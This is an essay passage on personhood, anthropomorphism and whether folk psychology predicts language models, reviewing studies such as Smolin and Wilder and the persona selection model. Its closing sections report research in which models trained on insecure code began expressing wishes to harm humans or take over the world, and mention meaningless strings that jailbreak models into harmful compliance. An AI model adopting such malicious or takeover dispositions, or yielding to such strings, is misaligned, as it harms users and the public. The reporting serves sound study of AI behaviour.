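Dennett thinks the concept of a person describes an ideal that human beings only approximate, so any threshold for counting as a person would be arbitrary. He therefore doesn't conclude that anything meeting all six conditions is a person. He adds that we become less sure someone is a person when it matters most, which is when we are deciding whether to blame him. Evidence that a man knowingly and freely did wrong supports blaming him, but it also shows him falling short of the ideal, and so gives us a reason to doubt that he is a person at all. This seems exaggerated. A burglar who knows that burglary is wrong may still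 be able to give his reasons, keep an appointment and be persuaded not to do it again.

### Personhood as an interface

In software, an interface is a set of rules for using a program without knowing how its code works. Kevin Simler's blog post *Personhood* (Melting Asphalt, 2014) describes being a person in these terms. In his account, people who follow certain rules are easy for strangers to deal with, and in return the strangers take them at their word, reason with them and don't use force. What goes on inside them doesn't matter as long as they follow the rules.

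Keeping promises is central to the concept of a person. Simler says a person has to maintain the appearance of being a single agent with steady preferences, although moods change and nobody manages it all the time. Small children constantly break promises because they haven't yet learned to maintain that appearance. As they grow up, they find that life with other people goes more smoothly when they do.

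A person must also give reasons and be willing to accept them. Simler compares reasons to money, which people inspect before accepting and sometimes counterfeit. Even a counterfeit reason can help predict what someone will do next. Suppose the neighbour really stayed in her deckchair because the sun was out, and made up her concern for the baby. Once she has given that excuse, she will find it awkward to start mowing while the baby is asleep, or to go on sitting there after the family has left.

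One of Simler's requirements is that a person must have something to lose. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that a company benefits from its "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court. Similarly, adults may hesitate to do business with a clever twelve-year-old because the law would go easy on him if he cheated them. Simler suggests they would trust him more if he could agree to face adult punishments.

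The inverse planning formula gives a rough idea of how much a promise could help. Suppose the neighbour is equally likely to feel energetic or lazy on Saturday. Mowing has a utility of +1 if she feels energetic and −1 if she feels lazy, sitting in the deckchair has a utility of 0, and β is 1. The probability that she will mow is then 0.73 if she is energetic and 0.27 if she is lazy. The man next door doesn't know which she will be, so he puts the chance at 0.5. Now suppose she has promised to mow, and breaking her word would reduce her utility by 2. The probabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.73, and his estimate rises to 0.84. The promise also makes her mood matter less, so he can predict her better without knowing it.

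The numbers are invented, and a detached observer could get the same result by treating the neighbour's reluctance to break her word as one more desire. For that observer, the concept of a person only adds more things to attribute to her. It adds more for the people who deal with her. The man next door can ask her for the promise, and she is reluctant to break it partly because he would mind. Asking therefore makes her easier to predict, whereas the chess player can't make the computer easier to predict by holding it to anything.

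Simler finds this idea satisfying but has no experiments to support it. It explains promises between people who expect to meet again better than it explains why people keep promises to the dying. He also describes how friends who start to blame a woman's broken promises on depression may stop holding her to what she says. This gives her less reason to keep her word. She may then break more promises, which seems to confirm that her friends were right. If this happens often, the objective attitude can help produce the unreliability that was supposed to justify it. Psychologists could test this by following people before and after a diagnosis.

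### Ships, rivers and obligations

Simler thinks people earn their standing as persons by how they behave. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, place more weight on what a community decides. They define personhood as a bundle of obligations, some owed by the person and some owed to the person. The bundle has to be *addressable*, meaning it belongs to something that others can identify, communicate with and, if necessary, punish. Like Simler, they focus mainly on how strangers deal with each other, but they think a community can separate the obligations and apply different ones to different things.

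Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it has done. Nobody thinks the ship is to blame, but it is in the harbour, while its owner may be abroad or hidden behind a series of companies. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. The law recognises the river as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to look after it. It does not say that the river is conscious.

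Simler and Dennett would not count the ship or the river as a person, since neither can make promises or give reasons. Their legal status doesn't help anyone predict them either, and predicting whether the Whanganui will flood still takes hydrology. The ship's status may help to predict its owner, who has a reason to pay for the damage if he would otherwise lose the ship. So the ship and the river are persons in the moral or legal sense, but not in the sense that makes the neighbour easy to understand.

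Leibo and colleagues developed the proposal for AI systems. They ask which obligations it would be useful to assign to an AI, whereas Ward and others have looked for conditions an AI would have to meet to be a person. Leibo and colleagues imagine a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court may find nobody to hold responsible, so they suggest that the court could seize the system's money or revoke its right to operate.

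They also explain why this might not work. A swindler can't easily get a new body and new acquaintances, but a software agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, and it would then have little to lose by breaking its promises. The ordinary method relies heavily on the seldom-noticed fact that human beings can't get rid of their reputations in a few days.

### What about infants?

A baby can't keep promises, give reasons or lose a reputation. Simler says that a screaming infant is less of a person than the wildest ten-year-old, and Dennett lists infants among the human beings to whom we deny personhood, or at least important parts of it. This idea of personhood may accurately describe whom people can bargain with, but it would be an appalling account of who matters, because it would make hurting a baby less serious than hurting an adult.

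Critics can therefore object that calling personhood a shortcut confuses what makes persons matter with how people recognise and deal with them. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be answerable for their actions, and their families don't love or protect them in the hope that they will be. So the objection stands even though babies will be answerable one day.

Someone can also predict a person well and still treat him cruelly. *Humanism*, an article published for the American Philosophical Association, describes critics of the idea that people commit atrocities because they see their victims as less than human. These critics argue that torturers often know their victims are human, and that some act cruelly for that very reason. A torturer who threatens a prisoner's family is relying on an accurate idea of what the prisoner loves and fears, and may be very good at predicting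 him.

The objection succeeds against the view that people matter morally because they are easy to deal with, but not against the claim that treating people as answerable helps us understand them. In a note added in 2015, Simler says that his account was only meant to describe how people behave. He thinks that children and people with addictions deserve humane treatment, but that the argument for it comes from empathy and not from the rules of personhood. He is right to separate how people behave from how they should be treated. But people feel more empathy for some than for others, and mistreating a disabled man would be just as wrong if nobody felt for him.

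Leibo and colleagues handle the example of infants better. Because they separate rights from responsibilities, they can say that a baby has a right to care but no duties, and that she gains more rights and duties as she grows up. They reject the further question of what makes her matter. They argue that philosophers who base personhood on the capacity to suffer can't explain obligations like those towards the river. They also imagine a family that has talked for decades to an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages. The family might feel bound to preserve the AI, and being told that it felt no pain wouldn't change their minds.

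These examples show that people can have obligations that don't depend on suffering, but a baby's suffering could still matter. A person could have a duty to the river because of its place in a community and a duty to the baby because she can be hurt.

The pragmatists' reply also leaves unclear what is wrong when a community gives some people no rights. They note that Aristotle didn't regard women or slaves as able to take part in the city's moral and political life. Leibo and colleagues say that we can criticise a set of norms by pointing to the harm it does or by appealing to a different set. But evidence that slavery harms slaves will persuade only people who already think slaves matter morally. They also say that a theory is untenable if it implies that most people are immoral. In a society where most people accepted slavery, this principle would have counted against those who opposed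 it.

They may well be right that philosophical arguments seldom persuade a whole community to change, but they don't think anyone can say whether the community was mistaken without relying on some set of norms. Someone who believes that slaves had a claim to decent treatment before their society recognised it has to explain where that claim came from. It can't have come from a decision the society hadn't yet made, and it surely didn't come from how easy the slaves were to predict.

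## When do people treat machines as having minds?

People often talk to machines as if they had thoughts, without giving them any rights or duties. This differs from how a court can treat a ship, which may count as a person although nobody supposes that it thinks. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) cites research in which 79% of people scolded their computers for not doing what they were supposed to, and 73% cursed them.

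In psychology, *anthropomorphism* means attributing humanlike traits, especially mental states, to things that aren't human. If people think about each other's minds because they have no causal model of each other, they might also attribute a mind to any machine that puzzles them.

### Triangles with motives

People can see motives in things much simpler than a computer. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film mostly in geometric terms. Nearly all the others described people interacting, typically with the big triangle bullying the other two and chasing the circle around a house.

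Heider later wrote, in a passage that Waytz and colleagues quote, that the film of three moving shapes is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" to anyone who sees only movements, and that motives give it a structure. A viewer would struggle to remember where the shapes were at each moment, but can easily remember that a bully chased two friends and they got away.

Heider and Simmel arranged the movements in their film to suggest a story, so the fact that students saw one doesn't show that people find minds in just any movement. It also doesn't show that the students thought a triangle was alive.

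Rose (2021) argues in *Mentalizing Objects* that people look for purposes even where nobody has put any. In one of his experiments, people read about a man who finds a glowing rock containing microorganisms that feed on its minerals. The microorganisms are dying because they can't reach the deeper minerals, so he smashes the rock into three pieces. People tended to say that the rock had survived if the microorganisms recovered and the glow came back, but that he had destroyed it if the glow faded. Rose concludes that people see agency and purpose throughout nature, and that they take order as the most basic sign of an agent. But people can see a purpose in something without treating it as having a mind. They can think that a rock is for housing microorganisms without thinking that it believes or wants anything, much as one-year-olds may expect a circle to take the shortest path without any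 idea of what it believes.

### Why some things seem to have minds

People anthropomorphise some things far more than others, and some people do it more than others. *On Seeing Human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposes an explanation that psychologists call the three-factor theory.

People are more likely to see a mind in something that readily reminds them of human beings. Everyone knows a lot about people, starting with themselves, and this knowledge is easy to apply to anything that looks or moves like a person. Young children know less about other things, so they often anthropomorphise animals, but they do so less as they learn how animals differ from people.

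The next factor is the wish for company. Lonely people are more likely to anthropomorphise pets and gadgets, and people made to feel lonely in experiments describe their pets as more humanlike. The last factor is *effectance motivation*, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) applies the same two motives to other people, since we want the company of our friends but have to anticipate what our enemies will do.

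The wish to predict is the factor relevant to causal models. Someone who can't tell what a machine will do next may reason about it as they would about a person, because that is the best method they have. Waytz and colleagues add in a note that people may instead use a more suitable concept if the thing brings one to mind. For example, a mechanic whose mower won't start has the concept of a blocked carburettor.

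### Gadgets that do as they please

Waytz and colleagues tested this part of the theory in six studies, beginning by asking students about their own computers. The more often a student's computer went wrong, the more it seemed to the student to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63 others). But a computer that often goes wrong may also be old, or belong to someone who doesn't understand computers, so the researchers turned to experiments.

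In the first experiment, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, a furry alarm clock on wheels. Some participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on the owner when the snooze button was pressed. Others read that Clocky would do one or the other, and that the owner could not choose which. Each participant read predictable descriptions of half the gadgets and unpredictable descriptions of the other half, and rated on a 7-point scale how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The instructions were to take these words literally. The average rating was 2.02 for the unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for the predictable ones.

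The participants rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive and less efficient, so they didn't simply like them more. When the researchers asked 39 other people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, 62% said predictable movement, so it doesn't seem that unpredictability just reminds people of human beings.

Twenty-three more people rated the gadgets in a brain scanner, this time on a 5-point scale, and the gap was wider, at 2.73 against 1.58. A region at the front of the brain that is often active when people think about other minds was more active for the unpredictable gadgets. That region also helps process rewards and prediction errors, so its activity is weak evidence that participants were thinking about a gadget's mind. Participants had also just passed a quiz on which gadgets were unpredictable, so they may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for.

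The researchers then let 55 visitors to a Chicago museum put ten yes-or-no questions to a robot called Asimo, which answered at random. For some visitors it said yes half the time, for others it said yes eight times out of ten, and for the rest it said no eight times out of ten. Visitors attributed more of a mind to the version that said yes half the time than to the other two taken together, although the difference from the mostly-yes version alone was not significant. In the last two studies, people anthropomorphised more when they had an incentive to predict something correctly, and people who had anthropomorphised things found them more predictable.

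These results support the idea that people attribute minds to things they can't otherwise predict, but the effect on ratings of the gadgets was small. Even the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2 on a scale that starts at 1, so most people thought they had hardly any mind. The descriptions also didn't separate unpredictability from lack of control, because an owner who can't predict Clocky can't control it either.

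The participants had no causal model of the predictable gadgets either. They didn't know how Clocky's motor worked in either version, but in the predictable one they had a rule for what it would do. So ignorance of the mechanism isn't enough to make people treat a machine as having a mind. They do that when the design stance fails to predict what the machine will do, which is also when the mower's owner might start pleading with it. Epley makes the same point about a car in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. People take a car for granted when it starts, but when it won't, they "give it a mind" and get angry at it.

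It is less clear that treating a machine as having a mind helps people predict it. Participants in the final study felt that they could predict things better, but people can feel this without being right. Inverse planning gives a reason for doubt, because random behaviour carries no information about goals. Asimo had no goals to infer from its answers, so a visitor who thought it was being stubborn would have guessed its next answer no better than chance.

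### Choosing between models

Rose thinks people infer agency from order, while Waytz and colleagues found that people infer minds from unpredictability. Both could be right if people choose whichever explanation best fits a thing's behaviour.

Burger and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental inference*, propose that people do something like this. They point out that people recognise many types of minds, including those of newborn babies, pets and wild animals they rarely meet. On their account, the observer has several models of how behaviour could come about, each with a different kind of mind behind it, and compares how well they explain what the thing does. The calculation is Bayes' rule again, applied to models where inverse planning applies it to goals:

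P(model | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | model) × P(model)

Suppose the neighbour buys a robot mower, and the man next door wonders whether it remembers where it has been. In one model it turns at random whenever it reaches an edge, so it heads for uncut grass half the time. In the other it has a memory and heads for uncut grass nine times out of ten. He starts by giving the memory model a probability of 0.2. (All these numbers are invented.)

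- If the mower's first turn takes it to uncut grass, the probability that it has a memory rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or about 0.31.
- If its first five turns all do so, the probability rises to about 0.83.
- If only three of the five do so, the probability falls to about 0.06.

Order in the mower's turns is therefore evidence of a memory if a memory would produce that kind of order. The random model makes every sequence of turns equally likely, so it becomes less likely relative to the memory model when the mower does what the memory model predicts, and more likely when it doesn't.

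The same reasoning may explain why people saw the unpredictable gadgets as having slightly more of a mind. Someone might be 90% sure that a gadget does whatever its owner sets it to do, and think there is an 8% chance that it acts at random and a 2% chance that it has a will of its own. If she learns that the owner can't set it, she can rule out the first possibility. If the other two explain its behaviour equally well, their probabilities rise to 80% and 20%. A will is now ten times as likely as before, even though the gadget has done nothing to suggest one. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the results better than a wish to feel in control does.

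Burger and Jara-Ettinger showed people short videos in the style of Heider and Simmel's film and asked what the agent in each could represent in its mind. People answered accurately after a few seconds. The researchers had decided what each agent could represent, so they could check the answers in a way that nobody can for a dog.

People have many models to choose from, so they don't have to decide between a human mind and no mind. Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, reviews studies of what people believe about robots and finds that adults are quite comfortable with the idea that a robot perceives, remembers and has goals. Only very young children seem unsure whether it is alive. She distinguishes what kind of thing a robot is, which people find hard to say, from what makes it act as it does, which is the more urgent question when they encounter one. To answer the second question,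 people apply psychology to robots and leave out biology. Weisman suggests testing how completely they leave it out. For example, someone who expected a robot to see badly at night or to refuse a self-destructive goal might be applying the limits of a living body without noticing.

### Four questions about robots

Psychologists who study this often ask people whether a robot has a mind, and the answers are hard to interpret. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, think researchers have been treating four different questions as one.

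- Does it help people to predict a robot if they attribute mental states to it?
- Does the robot have mental states?
- Do people believe that it has them?
- Which mental states do people attribute to it?

People can attribute mental states to something without believing it has them. Thellman and Ziemke give the example of Donald Duck chasing two chipmunks who have stolen his popcorn. Viewers explain the chase by his anger, though they know that a drawing isn't angry. We can't learn which mental states something really has from either what people attribute to it or what they believe about it. One research team told participants whether they were playing against a person or a robot, and concluded that participants didn't take the intentional stance towards the robot. Thellman and Ziemke object that the team confused what people believe about an opponent with which mental states they attribute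 to it.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. People who have just described a robot in mental terms may deny that it has a mind when asked directly. In one study, participants given a choice preferred to say that a robot had "identified" the location of a box rather than that it "knew" where the box was. Researchers disagree about which mental states people attribute to robots. Some have found that people attribute memory and planning to robots but no experiences, while others have found that people will say a robot can see the color red or smell a banana, but not feel pain or anger.

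Thellman and Ziemke complain that hardly anyone had tested whether attributing mental states to a robot helps people predict it. They suggest a version of the false-belief task with a robot in place of Maxi. Someone might move an object, for example, while the robot's camera points the other way. Predicting where the robot will search could be harder than predicting where a child will, because people may not know what the robot can detect. (Whether the method works on language models is a separate matter, and researchers have more evidence about it.)

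### Can two people agree on the prediction and disagree about the mind?

Suppose two people watch a robot mower approach a flower bed. Both say it wants to avoid the flowers and expect it to turn, but one thinks it really wants this while the other thinks it is a box of electronics. Dennett holds that this difference does not affect how they work out the prediction. Thellman and Ziemke similarly knew of no evidence that believing in a robot's mental states makes people better or worse at predicting what it will do.

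If that is right, researchers can study how people predict robots without asking what they think a robot is. But it is odd to say that the second person attributes a desire to the mower, because attributing a desire to something surely means believing that it has one. She can say that the mower wants to avoid the flowers without meaning it literally, but belief is always literal. On this view, what people attribute to a robot is the same as what they believe it has, so Thellman and Ziemke have three questions, not four.

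The second person must then be doing something else. She may be assuming the mower has a desire in order to predict what it will do, as a mathematician assumes a premise to see what follows. She may be using "It wants to avoid the flowers" as shorthand for a fact about the mower's sensors. Or she may be treating the mower as a fictional character, as people do when they say Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. The last possibility fits Heider and Simmel's students well. A questionnaire that records only what people say can't distinguish any of these from sincere belief.

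The two observers would still agree about the flower bed, but they might disagree about other cases. If the second person is thinking of a sensor, she may realize that its beam passes over low plants and expect the mower to run over the pansies. The first could work this out too, but his way of thinking about the mower gives him less reason to. Whether beliefs about a machine's mind affect predictions therefore needs testing, probably with unusual cases, since both people will be right in ordinary ones.

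### Machines that talk

Chatbots remind us of people more strongly than any earlier machine did, because until recently only people could hold a conversation. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call seeing a mind in language *linguistic pareidolia*, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. Users did this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their own statements into questions. The impression faded as a conversation with ELIZA went on, but with a language model it usually lasts, and knowing that the other party is a computer may not dispel it.

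How many people think that chatbots have experiences depends on how one asks. In a survey of 300 Americans that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, about two-thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT has experiences, including some who thought it very unlikely. People who used ChatGPT more tended to rate the possibility higher. Chatbots then were much less capable than today's.

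*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) examines how thinking of an AI as autonomous or sentient affects people's reactions to it. In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and looks things up. In the autonomous version, Corion turns on when a breeze cools the room and decides to read about wind instead of doing sums. In the sentient version, the breeze gives Corion intense pleasure. Other participants read that Corion lacked these capacities. All participants then rated Corion's mind on scales from 0 to 100.

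In the first experiment, people who read that Corion was autonomous rated its mind about 28 points higher than those who read that it wasn't. In the second, reading that Corion was sentient raised the rating by about 45 points. People also inferred capacities they hadn't read about. Those who read only that Corion was autonomous rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher, and those who read only that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. This carry-over was much smaller in the third and fourth experiments, where everyone read about both capacities.

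That last result seems the most useful for understanding real chatbots, because users seldom get a list of what a system can't do. Someone who watches an AI system choose its own next step may assume that it also has feelings, because the two go together in people. The experiments are less informative about what makes people think that a chatbot feels anything, because the participants who said Corion felt pleasure had already read that it did.

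Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy made people see AI as more of a threat in every experiment that tested it, though by only about half a point on a 7-point scale in the first. Sentience did so in one of three experiments. Both capacities generally made people more willing to say that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment, but neither consistently affected support for banning advanced AI.

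Many critics worry that journalists and companies encourage people to see minds in AI by writing that a model "thinks" or "hallucinates". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change readers' opinions. They edited real articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how the models think and make decisions, while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading one version. The researchers analysed the answers of 815 people, including 97 who read warnings about the dangers of AI instead.

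The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The participants' opinions could still be changed, since those who read the warnings thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. They also used more anthropomorphic language themselves afterwards.

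This is good evidence that a few mental verbs won't quickly change someone's view of AI policy. But Hou and colleagues asked mainly about jobs, safety, and who is to blame when AI does harm. They didn't ask whether AI systems have thoughts or feelings, so they could have missed a change in participants' views on that. A more complete change of presentation can have an effect. In another experiment, 470 people watched short videos that encouraged them to see language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion videos attributed a wider range of mental capacities to the models than the others did.

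### Is it a mistake?

Critics of treating machines as having minds argue that people take fluent language as evidence of capacities it doesn't establish. Freire and colleagues list 21 concerns about anthropomorphising AI, including harm to users' feelings and to their ability to judge what a system tells them. Critics worry most about children, the elderly and people who are ill, who may rely on a chatbot as they would on a friend. *Social Cognition Unbound* adds that seeing something as humanlike affects whether people hold it accountable and whether they think it deserves moral concern, so a mistake about a machine's mind could lead to mistakes about how to treat it.

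The argument for describing machines in mental terms is that it is often the shortest way to say something true about them. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in 1979 that we may need mental terms to give a reasonably brief account of what we know about a machine's state. He thought they were unnecessary for a thermostat, which anyone can understand without them. But if a delivery robot keeps turning back, "It thinks the door is locked" may be the clearest thing a technician can say about it, and it suggests what to do.

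Some argue that the habit is worth having even if it often misleads. The psychologist Justin Barrett has suggested that people evolved to detect agents too readily, because running from a bush that moved in the wind does much less harm than ignoring a predator behind it. This may well explain why the habit is so strong, but it doesn't justify applying it to chatbots, where wrongly seeing a mind can do more harm than missing one. For example, a man may be seriously harmed if he confides in a chatbot because he thinks it cares about him.

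These positions conflict less than they appear to, because critics and defenders mostly have different mental states in mind. Freire and colleagues say that not every psychological description of an AI system is mistaken, and they want people to consider each capacity separately. McCarthy's argument covers beliefs and goals, which are worth attributing to a machine because they make its behaviour easier to describe and predict. It doesn't support the idea that the machine enjoys anything. People tend to infer feelings from beliefs and goals, as Pauketat and colleagues' participants did when they read that Corion made its own decisions and concluded that it could feel.

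People may also slide from treating a machine as an agent to treating it as a person. If a user asks a chatbot to remind him about a meeting and it replies, "I'll remind you tomorrow", he can sensibly infer that it has understood the request. But if he relies on the reply as he would on a colleague's promise, he is assuming that something will keep track of the time after he closes the chat window. He would never need to check this with a colleague, but he does need to know whether the chatbot can set an alarm.

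## Do language models behave as folk psychology predicts?

A *language model* is an AI system trained to predict text, which after further training can hold conversations or carry out tasks. Someone who relies on a chatbot's reply is making a prediction about a language model, and researchers can check whether predictions of this kind come true. They can put the same question to a model thousands of times with small changes, which no neighbour would put up with. So far, what a capable model says about the facts of a case has been a good guide to what it will decide about that case, but what it says about itself has been a poor guide to how it will behave. (Whether a model that people can predict in this way really has beliefs is a separate question.)

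### One number behind sixteen answers

If the neighbour thinks it will probably rain, she will say so when asked, bring in the washing and refuse to bet on a dry afternoon. Anyone who sees her do one of these things can predict the others. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether language models' answers are connected in the same way.

The study gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile, such as that of a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and considered whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and considered which of two groups would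 have the higher average result.

The researchers asked for 16 outputs about each case. Three were estimates of how likely something was, given as a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between ranges. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve were decisions on stated terms. For example, the researchers might tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, say that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offer a bet that gained four points if the patient was ill and lost one if he wasn't. Anyone trying to get the best average result should say yes to all three whenever the probability of disease is above 20%.

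Smolin and Wilder then supposed that all 16 answers depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the patient was ill. They inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

If the number could be connected to the answers in any way, it could encode any behaviour and the idea would be empty, so the researchers allowed only simple connections. For yes-or-no decisions they used a *logit model*, a standard curve on which the chance of a yes rises steadily with the degree of belief. Each question has a threshold, the degree of belief at which the language model is equally likely to say yes or no, and a slope, which sets how sharply it switches between them. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.2 and a steep slope, the language model might say yes 8% of the time when its degree of belief is 0.1 and 95% of the time when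 it is 0.4. With a shallow slope, the figures might be 40% and 62%, and knowing what the language model believed would hardly help predict its answer. The slope plays much the same role as β in inverse planning.

The researchers fitted these curves on four fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. They inferred the hidden number from a model's three estimates alone and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then did the reverse, predicting the estimates from the decisions. Their main measure was *concordance*. For yes-or-no decisions, it is calculated from pairs of cases where the model said yes to one and no to the other. Concordance is the share of these pairs in which the prediction gave a higher chance of a yes to the case where the model said yes. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

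The highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed the models' ranking on an outside index of ability. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible curve made almost no difference, so one number and a simple curve seem to be enough for these tasks.

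### New wordings and new subjects

These predictions concerned new cases but familiar kinds of question. Knowing what someone believes should also help us predict other kinds of behaviour. For example, someone who has only heard a neighbour talk about the weather can still guess how she would bet on it.

Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted the curves on two of the three kinds of terms, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted how the models would respond to the third, such as bets. They also fitted them on two domains and predicted the third, and finally changed both the terms and the domain. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 on these yes-or-no decisions, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. The predictions were less accurate in Werewolf when they used only the models' estimates. For weaker models, the predictions became much less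 accurate, so an observer would have to learn separately how such a model responds to each kind of question.

The weaker models also responded differently to requests that should have been equivalent. Many of them needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. A person who disliked gambling might do the same, and Smolin and Wilder don't say whether it is irrational. They think even these models had something like degrees of belief, but were bad at turning them into numbers or applying a stated rule. In the strongest model they examined closely, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, such differences were largely absent.

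Fodor's advice to "ask me!" works well here. For the best models, a single stated probability gave researchers more than 90% of the predictive success they got from all the other answers.

However, it matters which conversation the answer comes from. In another experiment, two models reasoned about each of 30 cases five separate times and gave five estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case came from differences between its pieces of reasoning. The researchers could usually still predict something about a model's decisions from answers that followed different reasoning, but generally less than from answers that followed the same reasoning. The neighbour may change her mind too, but we can go by her latest opinion, whereas a language model can be in thousands of conversations at once and reach a different opinion in each.

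### What a yes-or-no decision leaves out

We can use a belief to predict what an agent will do only if we also know what the agent wants. In most of these questions, the researchers supplied the desire by stating how bad a mistake would be. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model has goals of its own or how it would pursue them.

All 16 questions also concerned the same fact, and the instructions told the model to reason before each answer. Any system that estimated probabilities consistently and followed instructions would do well. The weaker models' results show that this isn't trivial, but people expect much more of one another. No model in the experiment had to carry out a plan over several days, resist pressure or keep a promise. Smolin and Wilder say researchers still need to find out whether beliefs predict behaviour beyond single decisions.

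The predictor was also a statistical program that had seen thousands of a model's answers, whereas an ordinary person may have only a single remark to go on. The study shows that capable models behave consistently enough for someone to predict them from their beliefs, but it doesn't show that ordinary users can do so.

### The assistant as a character

It is odd that folk psychology works on language models at all, since their mechanisms have so little in common with a brain's. Simulation theory, for example, says we can predict others because their minds are like ours. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation that doesn't require similar mechanisms. They work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and credit the basic idea to several earlier writers.

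Developers first train a model to predict how text continues. Much of this text is by or about people, and continuing it well requires keeping track of what those people believe and want. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been trying to get the same job for months. To write the next sentence, a model has to predict what a man in David's position might do. In this way it learns to portray many characters.

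The developers then train the model further on conversations between a user and an assistant, rewarding helpful replies. According to the persona selection model, this second stage mainly selects and refines one of the characters that the model can already portray. On this view, the user is dealing with that character, the assistant, much as a theatre audience follows what Hamlet wants rather than what Shakespeare wanted. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the character, but that it may be a mistake to attribute them to the underlying model.

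If they are right, people can use folk psychology on an assistant for the same reason they can use it on Linda and David. An author who writes about people has to make the characters behave like people, even though characters have no brains.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from training that had unexpected effects. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world, though the code contained nothing about either. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a stranger's program may well be malicious in other ways, and the training seems to have made the assistant more like that sort of person. In a stranger example, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states,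 as it did for a time in the nineteenth century.

The effect depends on what the behaviour implies about whoever does it. When the user's message in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the model learns to produce the same code but doesn't become malicious in general. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. (Jones and Harris's students should have made a similar allowance for essays written to order.)

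One team also looked inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity that strongly controlled the spread of bad behaviour. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. This links the new behaviour to something the model had learned from text about people, which researchers could not have shown from the behaviour alone.

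An observer who reasons about an assistant's character is therefore using traits much as people use them on each other. Someone who catches a colleague falsifying an expenses claim, for example, will also trust his sales figures less. Observers overestimate how far people's traits carry over from one situation to another, but the researchers were surprised by how far traits carried over in models.

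That surprise is also a reason for caution, because the persona selection model mostly explains these results after the fact. It does make some testable predictions. For instance, if assistants draw on descriptions of AI systems in their training text, adding descriptions of badly behaved ones should make an assistant behave worse. Tice and colleagues found that it did, and that descriptions of well-behaved ones had the opposite effect. But Marks and colleagues don't measure how often people who use the model to reason about an assistant predict its behavior correctly. They say only that they have found this reasoning useful for several years.

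### Mistakes that no character would make

Assistants also do things that would be very odd in a person. Models that can do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then apologised and said yes. Researchers have found meaningless strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

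Marks and colleagues think these failures come from the underlying model, which acts as an author, rather than from the assistant character it writes. A novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a scientist who says so, however brilliant the scientist is supposed to be. Similarly, the underlying model may be trying to portray a competent assistant but lack the ability.

This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because person-like behaviour can be attributed to the assistant's character and any other behaviour to the author's limitations. Observers have similar freedom when they revise what they think a neighbour believes. To predict what an assistant will do, an observer needs to know beforehand when the portrayal is likely to fail, and the theory gives little guidance about that.

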